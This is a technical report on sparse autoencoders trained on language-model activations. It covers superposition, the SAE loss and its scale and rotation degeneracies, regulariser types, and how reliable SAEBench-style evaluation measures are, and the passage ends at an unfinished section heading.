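# Regularising sparse autoencoders trained on neural network activations

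## Sparse autoencoders and why they need regularising

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each direction represents something a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. The basic training objective has many solutions, which can differ in what the directions mean, and that meaning is what users care about. Researchers therefore add penalties or constraints to the training, called regularisers.

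### Neurons, features and superposition

At every layer, a language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an activation. In many layers each number belongs to one neuron, but finding out what makes each neuron active is a poor way to interpret the activation, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that becomes active on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Similarly, a neuron in a well-known vision model reacts to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

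The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this view, a layer represents more features (properties of the input, such as being written in French) than it has dimensions. Each feature has a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Only $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A layer can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, if some overlap between their directions does little harm.

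The harm is interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each present with probability $p$, share a single number, which equals the first feature minus the second. A readout that treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If $p$ is one per cent, this readout accounts for about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for at most 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

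Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning seldom present. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature along its direction also picks up about 31 per cent of each neighbour's value.

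It is less certain whether large language models do the same. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes. One is rotation. If two features' directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. An SAE may find interpretable directions in this case too, so finding them does not prove superposition.

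### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If features are sparse directions, one way to recover them is to find a set of directions such that every activation is a sum of only a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and identifies the task with sparse dictionary learning, an old problem in neuroscience and signal processing. Classical methods run a separate search for each activation, which is too slow for a language model's data. An SAE replaces this search with a learned encoder that takes one step.

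Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually several times $n$. The encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row per latent, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds one bias (a constant offset) per latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $z$ is the list of $m$ latent values. $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has one column per latent, the latent's feature direction $d_i$, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is an offset common to all reconstructions. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ plus the sum of the terms $z_i d_i$. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

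$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum is the L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Ideally, the penalty would be on L0, the number of active latents, but L0 does not change when a latent's value changes slightly, so it has no useful gradient for training.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

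An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in the primer to their paper *Position*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has more latents than inputs, so without the sparsity penalty it could simply copy its input. For example, it could use two latents for each neuron, one for the neuron's positive part and one for its negative part. The reconstruction would be perfect but useless, because the feature directions would just be the original neurons.

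An example with two neurons and three latents shows the effect of the penalty. Let $x = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, $b_{\mathrm{dec}} = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Latent | Encoder row | Bias | Sum before ReLU | Latent value | Feature direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 is active, so L0 is 1. The reconstruction is 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52), which differs from $x$ by (0.06, 0.08), giving a squared error of 0.01. The penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.39. Latents 1 and 2 could also reconstruct $x$ perfectly, with values 1.2 and 1.6, but their penalty would be 0.56. Latent 3 would reconstruct $x$ perfectly with a value of 2, but at a slightly higher loss of 0.40. The L1 penalty pulls latent values below their true size, an effect known as shrinkage.

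### What the loss leaves open

The first gap is one of scale. Halve the encoder row and bias of latent 3 and double its feature direction. The latent value falls to 0.95, the direction becomes (1.2, 1.6), and their product is still (1.14, 1.52). The reconstruction has not changed and neither has the number of active latents, but the penalty has dropped from 0.38 to 0.19. Nothing stops the process there. With a factor of a thousand in place of two, the penalty is 0.00038. In general

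$$z_i\, d_i = \frac{z_i}{c}\,(c\, d_i) \quad \text{for any } c > 0,$$

and because ReLU passes positive factors straight through, the encoder can always produce $z_i/c$. Training can therefore make the L1 term as small as one likes by shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder, with no gain in sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) extends the argument to any smooth penalty that has its minimum at zero. A deeper decoder does not generally remove the problem.

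One common remedy is to hold every feature direction at length 1. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a procedure that divides each decoder column by its length and removes the part of its gradient that points along the column, so that an update can change the column's direction but not its length. The other common remedy leaves the lengths free and weights the penalty by them, replacing $\sum_i |z_i|$ with $\sum_i |z_i|\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$. In the example, the penalty is then 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, the same as before rescaling, so rescaling gains nothing. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, use the weighted form, which avoids having to coordinate the normalisation with the optimiser. A method that fixes the number of active latents needs neither remedy, because rescaling does not change how many latents are active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*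 (2024) reports that unit length still improves reconstruction slightly for such SAEs.

The second gap is harder to close because very different dictionaries can reach the same loss even after the scale is fixed. Suppose latent 3 has a duplicate with the same direction, and the two split its activation equally, at 0.95 each. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty are unchanged, but the dictionary now uses two latents instead of one. Alternatively, one could be active on legal texts and the other on everything else. If the encoder can separate the two kinds of text, the loss is again the same, yet a person reading the latents would describe the network differently.

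SAEs have still more freedom in which latents they learn when features are not single directions. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that language models represent days and months as circles in a two-dimensional plane, though the interpretation is contested. If activations are spread evenly around such a circle, an SAE might have eight evenly spaced feature directions. Rotating all eight, along with the encoder, by any angle leaves the average loss unchanged but changes which part of the circle each latent covers.

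Even fixing the feature directions may not determine the encoder uniquely. Brzozowski and Chung consider a single latent that reconstructs a single activation with no biases and no sparsity penalty. Perfect reconstruction requires the inner product of the encoder row and the feature direction to be 1, but the row can have any component at right angles to that direction. Many latents and millions of activations constrain the encoder more, but Brzozowski and Chung argue that several basins of equal loss remain and that training runs with different random seeds settle in different ones.

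### Three aims that can come apart

An SAE should reconstruct activations accurately, and its latents should be interpretable and faithful. A latent is interpretable if a short description of it predicts when it will be active, on new inputs and near misses as well as on the examples that suggested the description. It is faithful if it captures something the network itself computes with, and testing this requires changing the network's activations and observing its output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these properties from usefulness for a task. A latent can help to steer a model even if the explanation of its role in the model's own computation is wrong.

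The standard loss directly measures only the first aim. It uses sparsity as a proxy for the second, assuming that a sum with fewer terms is easier to read, and omits the third. Shi and colleagues describe a case study by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which this omission matters. An SAE trained on reconstruction devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one direction along which the activations varied a great deal. Braun and colleagues then replaced the activation's component along that direction with its value from other inputs, at every token after the first, and the model's output barely changed. An SAE whose training also took account of the model's output and later layers used two latents for the same cluster. Squared error weights a direction by its variance, so the first SAE reduced its loss by devoting hundreds of latents to something the network hardly uses.

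The same mismatch appears in a milder form elsewhere. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 language models with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The higher target made little difference to explained variance, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

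### What counts as a regulariser

In statistics and most of machine learning, regularisation is used to reduce overfitting. A flexible model trained on too little data fits the noise in its training examples and then predicts poorly on new ones. A penalty on large weights, for instance, worsens the fit to the training data but improves predictions on new data, and the error on held-out data shows whether it has worked.

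Training data for an SAE is usually plentiful, because anyone who can run the network on more text can collect more activations. Brzozowski and Chung train on 50 million tokens and repeat their test with 500 million. Scarcity is a problem mainly for rare concepts, which may hardly occur even in a large sample. The main problem is that many solutions fit old and new data equally well, so a regulariser is needed to select among them. This is closer to the meaning of regularisation in inverse problems, such as rebuilding an image from incomplete measurements, where an extra assumption picks out one of the many answers that fit. Held-out reconstruction error therefore cannot settle whether an SAE regulariser is any good, especially since many regularisers make reconstruction worse by design.

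In this report, "regulariser" means any pressure on the autoencoder besides accurate reconstruction, whether it is a penalty, a hard constraint or deliberate corruption of the data. The L1 penalty counts, although it is part of the standard loss, and so does the unit-length constraint. The most useful way to distinguish the methods is by where they act.

| Where it acts | What it changes | Examples |
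|---|---|---|
| Latent values | Makes large or numerous values costly, or disturbs them during training | L1 penalty and its relatives; noise or dropout on the latents |
| Number of active latents | Sets or penalises the count itself | TopK, which keeps the k largest latents; L0 penalties with learned thresholds |
| Inputs | Corrupts what the SAE or the network receives | Noise or dropout on the activations; masked text |
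| Weights | Makes large encoder or decoder weights costly | L1 or L2 weight penalties |
| Directions | Restricts the geometry of the dictionary | Unit length; penalties on similar directions; encoder–decoder alignment |
| Training target | Changes what the SAE has to reproduce, or with which latents | Matching the model's output; nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must reconstruct on their own |

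Several of these ideas are older than their use in interpretability. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of an earlier generation of autoencoders, lists penalties on hidden units' biases, values and average activity, and notes that the variants had not been clearly compared.

The alignment constraint in the table comes from Brzozowski and Chung, who enforce the condition from their one-latent example by constructing the encoder so that each row has an inner product of exactly 1 with its feature direction. This removes a degree of freedom without adding a setting to tune. Perfect alignment is compatible with many dictionaries, so the constraint does not guarantee that the autoencoder finds the features the network uses.

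Regularisers from different rows of the table can also interfere with one another. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared weights of both encoder and decoder. If every feature direction already has length 1, the decoder's part of the penalty is a constant equal to the number of latents, so the penalty affects only the encoder's training.

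## How feature quality is measured and how far the measures can be trusted

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against one. They rely on indirect measures and judge a new regulariser by whether it improves scores on them. Most current measures belong to SAEBench, a suite of tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. The measures capture different properties, and some are unreliable, so what a claimed improvement means depends heavily on which measure was used.

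### Reconstruction

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the mean activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than predicting the mean activation. Like the training loss, it is biased towards high-variance directions.

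Cross-entropy loss recovered measures the damage to the network's predictions instead. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss of a language model, and it rises when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. A researcher computes it three times on the same text: with the model unchanged ($L$), with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer ($L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$), and with zeros in place of the activation ($L_0$). The usual definition is

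$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

Suppose the model's loss is 2.5 with its original activations, 2.7 with the SAE's reconstructions and 10.5 with the activations set to zero. The SAE then recovers 7.8 / 8.0, or 97.5 per cent, which sounds almost perfect even though the model's loss has risen by 8 per cent. Scores cluster near 1 because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much, so the increase in loss is often easier to judge.

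### Descriptions and probes

The automated interpretability score uses two language models. For each of 1,000 latents picked at random, SAEBench gives the first model the texts on which the latent was most active, and the model writes a short description. The second model uses the description to predict which of a set of new texts activate the latent, and the score is the share of its predictions that are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 100 new texts per latent, 50 of which activated it, so guessing would score about 0.5 in that version. A low score can come from a poor description as well as from a latent with no clear meaning.

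Sparse probing starts from a concept rather than a latent. The researcher takes texts with and without some property, such as being in French, and picks the $k$ latents that best separate the two groups, for instance those whose mean values differ most. The researcher then trains a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier, here called a probe) to predict the property from those $k$ latents alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that a single latent nearly matches the concept. SAEBench's original version uses five datasets. A later addition, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the probe's own L1 penalty on held-out data.

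When an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs, which generates a fake version of each latent that has the same correlations to the other latents but no link to the labels. The method keeps a latent only if it predicts the labels clearly better than its fake. Of 512 highly active latents in an SAE for a small language model, 129 passed this test for sentiment, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries. The experiment covered one model and one random seed.

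A probing score is evidence about a latent's interpretability but not its faithfulness, because even a latent that predicts something may have little influence on the model. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that predict when two Gemma 3 models will answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They discarded latents that mostly followed the format of the question and changed the remaining ones one at a time. These changes affected the model's preferences more than changes to randomly chosen latents did, but they rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The direction of the effect also varied with the prompt template and the order of the answers.

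### Interventions

Three SAEBench measures change latents and record the effect. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose the probe learns to recognise doctors from data in which all the doctors are men and all the other people are women. It can succeed by detecting gender. The researcher sets to zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe again on balanced data. If $A$ stands for accuracy on the balanced data, then

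$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ belongs to a probe with balanced training data. If the biased probe is right 60 per cent of the time, the unbiased one 90 per cent, and the repaired one 75 per cent, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes of the same kind, such as four professions, with one probe for each. For each profession, the researcher finds the $N$ latents whose removal most harms its probe and sets them to zero. The TPP score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three, averaged over the four professions. A high score means that the SAE represents each profession with its own latents. Both SCR and TPP measure the effect on a probe, not whether the language model's own output changes.

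RAVEL checks how replacing latent values changes the model's output. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) describes the procedure for cities. The model reads a prompt about Paris, and the researcher replaces some of the latent values at the city's token with their values for Tokyo. If those latents represent the country and nothing else, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Gradient descent selects the latents to replace by learning a mask whose entries, one per latent, settle at 0 (keep) or 1 (replace). The cause score is the rate at which the target attribute changes as intended, the isolation score is the rate at which the other attribute stays the same, and the disentangle score is their mean.

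Because the disentangle score is a mean, a crude intervention can score fairly well. Replacing nothing gives perfect isolation and no effect on the target, for a score of about 50 per cent. In one of Chaudhary and Geiger's tests, on plain neurons without any SAE, the mask replaced 89 per cent of the neurons. The country was correct in 96 per cent of cases and the continent was preserved in 46 per cent, so the score was 71 per cent. Across the main tests, plain neurons scored 71 to 73 per cent, the best of four SAEs scored 70 to 73, and a supervised method that learned directions from labelled examples scored 94 to 96. GPT-2 small therefore had directions that separate countries from continents, but the SAEs of 2024 had not isolated them.

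### Known features in synthetic data

In synthetic data the researcher invents the features and so knows the right answer. Each artificial activation is a sum of a few known directions $f_i$ plus, in some versions, a constant. After training an SAE on these activations, one can look for the feature direction closest to each true one:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \, \cos(f_i, d_j).$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues used it to test whether good reconstruction implies good features. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active on average in each activation. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

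One experiment compared TopK with three other kinds of SAE. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK dictionary.

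Real features vary greatly in frequency, so in a second version the frequencies ranged from about 0.0003 to 6 per cent, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nine features in ten, largely because the most frequent 9 per cent of the features supply nearly 60 per cent of all feature activity.

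Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of features active for each input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. They do not conclude that TopK is better in practice, because it showed no comparable advantage on real language-model activations.

### How repeatable the scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six SAEBench measures. In the simplest part of the audit, Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection, had about 65,000 latents for one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Because the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores was noise. Chanin used this spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be trusted at the 95 per cent level.

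| Measure | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 | 0.6% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 | 1% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 | 1.4% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 | 5% |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 18% |
| TPP, top 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 | 88% |

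If a score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and a difference must exceed a threshold of about $3.93\,s$. Averaging several evaluation runs per SAE lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, it falls to about $2.3\,s$ with three runs and $1.5\,s$ with five (the paper's printed values, 1.6 and 1.0, do not follow from the formula). The noise also varied up to about twofold between SAEs, so the table is a rule of thumb.

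Part of the noise in automated interpretability scores comes from the choice of latents. Scoring the same 1,000 latents every time reduced the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002.

These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs. Meeting them is not enough to show that one training method beats another, because training twice by the same method also produces SAEs with different scores. Chanin measured this variation by training four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variance came from the version, how much from the seed and how much from fluctuation between checkpoints.

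The version accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in only seven of the 34 measures. Pure noise almost never reached that share in simulation. Four of the seven were basic statistics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents that are ever active. The others were sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and RAVEL's disentangle score. For automated interpretability the share was 16 per cent, which is weak evidence of a real difference. This experiment is directly relevant to regularisers because their effects are often as small as the differences between these four versions, and many studies train each method only once.

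Larger differences between SAEs are easier to detect. Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with $k$ at 50 or 100, and saved 28 checkpoints of each. The spread in explained variance between these four SAEs was 14 times its fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes but only 1.8 for automated interpretability. The measures also agreed more when the SAEs differed more. Chanin measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the SAEs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It averaged 0.44 for the four dissimilar SAEs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka versions. When SAEs are nearly alike, a researcher who tries enough measures will probably find one that favours the new method.

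### Scores against known features

A repeatable measure can still be consistently wrong. To test whether higher scores mean better features, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark more realistic than the one above. It has 16,384 features whose frequencies vary widely. Of these, 10,880 form trees, where a feature below the root can be active only if its parent is, much as "poodle" implies "dog". Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five architectures and seven levels of L0.

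When the true features are known, two scores measure an SAE's quality. The mean correlation coefficient is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's feature directions and the true directions, paired one to one. The F1 score measures how well the inputs that activate each latent match those where its best-matching true feature is active. As L0 rises, latents become active on inputs where their feature is absent, which lowers F1 even though the directions may still match well.

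Sparse probing was reasonably reliable. Its rank correlation with the mean correlation coefficient was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that involved features common enough for the SAEs to represent. For concepts made only of rarer features, where a good measure should show no relation, it was between −0.41 and 0.23. But probing becomes less able to distinguish between SAEs when they are good. At $k = 16$, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while the mean correlation coefficients ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

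TPP and SCR did badly. With ten latents removed, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality, but 0.42 for features that the SAEs had no room to represent. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, with directions and latent values that exactly matched the first 4,096 features. With ten latents removed, its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

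Training checkpoints of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B showed the same problem in real activations. TPP with 50 or more latents fell during training for all four SAEs. SCR with ten latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, in one case by 0.065 per billion training tokens, which is twice the smallest reliable difference for SCR. A researcher who relied on these scores would conclude that training made the SAEs worse.

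The fixed number of latents removed is a likely cause, though Chanin does not establish one. In a perfect dictionary a single latent represents gender, so removing ten also deletes nine that represent other things, possibly including the profession that the probe is supposed to detect. In a poor dictionary gender is spread over many latents, and removing ten or even 500 is closer to the number needed. The measure can therefore penalise an SAE for the concentration it is meant to reward. TPP scores are also close to zero when $N$ is small, which makes them smaller than the noise. SCR also depends on how the probe is trained: changing the probe's batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation with true quality from 0.79 to 0.54 in a related test.

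Chanin advises against using either measure, and the evidence supports him, although all the validity tests rest on one family of synthetic data. Automated interpretability and RAVEL have not been validated this way because both need real language. Chanin also left out SAEBench's measure of feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead, because the measure detects one fault rather than rating overall quality. Its noise and validity therefore remain open questions, which matters because several regularisers aim to reduce absorption.

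### Autoencoders with random parts

A measure can also be tested on an SAE that should score badly. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790 and sae-probes at 0.881, while sparse probing moved only from 0.858 to 0.857. These three measures use only the encoder, so a regulariser that acts on feature directions can affect them only by changing the encoder. Scores on TPP, SCR and RAVEL fell sharply, as they should, with RAVEL's disentangle score dropping from 0.697 to 0.290.

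An SAE with random weights and the same L0 did worse than the trained one on every measure but still scored 0.744 on sparse probing at $k = 5$ and 0.694 on automated interpretability. A score of 0.75 on either measure is therefore hardly better than an untrained SAE's.

Researchers can also randomise the language model itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports results for SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, their interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those of SAEs for the trained models. Random networks have learned nothing, but their activations still depend on the text, so latents can follow patterns in the text. According to a second-hand account in a comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other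 researchers accepted the result but traced part of it to the scoring pipeline.

Korznikov and colleagues went further and trained SAEs in which some part stayed at or near its random starting point. They built three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
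- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder's weight rows are random and fixed, while the thresholds and the decoder train.

In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, described there as causal editing. The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, as can be seen in the full results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, which are means over three training runs at an L0 of 160.

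| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs 30 times on each measure, across two models, three layers and two architectures. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing at $k = 1$ and in 20 on causal editing. Each comparison used three runs per side, and a test on so few runs can easily miss a modest difference, so the remaining cases do not show that the SAEs are equal.

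### Do the measures fail, or the autoencoders?

When a frozen SAE matches a trained one, either the measure misses what training adds or training adds little. Chanin's shuffled decoder helps to decide which is true for probing and automated interpretability. Both measures use only the encoder, and the two decoder baselines have fully trained encoders. Their good scores therefore show that the measures are poor evidence about feature directions, but show little about the SAEs. The Frozen Encoder is a fairer test of these two measures, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7 on automated interpretability.

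RAVEL does use the decoder, so its tie with the Soft-Frozen Decoder is harder to dismiss. "Near random" is a generous description of this baseline, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $d_0$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $d_0$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a given random start. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever feature it needs. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction, but this excludes close alignment and not partial alignment. Their stricter versions are more telling. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the most a latent can gain is about 0.31, and causal editing still scored 0.681. Since RAVEL can replace many latents at once,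 a set of mediocre directions may add up to the right change. If so, the score reflects the dictionary as a whole and is weak evidence about individual latents.

At other layers, RAVEL scores barely differed between trained SAEs and baselines. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama 3 8B, one baseline had zero explained variance and its probes performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Ties at these layers are uninformative because even an SAE that reconstructs nothing scores about the same.

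The synthetic experiment does point to a failure of the SAEs themselves, because the true features are known and can be compared with the learned ones without a proxy. Three architectures with the right size and sparsity missed more than 90 per cent of the true features. Training settings may partly explain this. On SynthSAEBench, with an L0 of 20, Korznikov and colleagues found average similarities of only 0.31 to 0.44 for the same three architectures and 0.64 for TopK. Chanin's SAEs, trained with the benchmark's recommended settings, scored at least 0.55 on his one-to-one version of the measure, though the two versions are not strictly comparable.

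The measures cannot establish that an SAE has found a network's features, and SAEs can miss most of the features even when they reconstruct well. These failures do not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict against the method. They also observed that explained variance in one run had reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, against a final 0.86, while most feature directions had barely moved from their random starts. An SAE can evidently achieve much of its final reconstruction quality before its feature directions have learned much.

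### Probes on raw activations

The comparisons so far are between SAEs. A more practical comparison is between an SAE and the methods a researcher could use without one. The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information about a concept that the activation lacks. An SAE could still represent the concept in a form that is easier for a probe to detect, which should help most when labelled examples are few or faulty.

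*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes under four difficult conditions: scarce data, unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and covariate shift, in which the test data differ systematically from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression with scarce data, with wrong labels and under covariate shift. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 for a probing task relevant to safety, and announced in the report's title that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Chanin also cites work by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which steering a model with SAE latents was less effective than prompting it.

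These results are evidence against the common view that high sparse-probing accuracy shows an SAE is useful. They do not show that latents are uninterpretable. An SAE learns latents without the named concepts and labelled examples that a supervised probe needs, so it may reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for. When comparing regularisers, the raw-activation probe is a valuable fixed reference because its accuracy does not depend on how the SAE is trained. Researchers can use it to judge how much a small gain of one SAE over another matters.

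### Reading a claimed improvement

- Compare SAEs with the same dictionary size and the same L0, preferably at several values of L0. Allowing more active latents usually improves reconstruction on its own.
- Look for several training runs per method and a gap that exceeds the spread between them. A gap below the thresholds tabulated above may be noise even for a single pair of SAEs.
- Check that the measure uses the part of the SAE that the regulariser changes. Automated interpretability and sparse probing do not use the feature directions.
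- Find out what an untrained or partly frozen SAE scores on the same test, and judge the gain from there and not from zero.
- Give little weight to gains that appear only on TPP or SCR.
- In synthetic data, see whether the SAE recovers rare features as well as frequent ones, and whether features can occur together as they do in real text.
- For a claim about faithfulness, look for an intervention that changes the model's output. For a claim about usefulness, look for a comparison with a probe on the raw activations.

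## The L1 penalty and the methods that replaced it

Penalising L1 instead of L0 makes an SAE trainable, but it also shrinks latent values and removes weak signals. Several replacements introduced since 2024 fix the shrinkage but still lose weak signals.

### Why L1 stands in for L0

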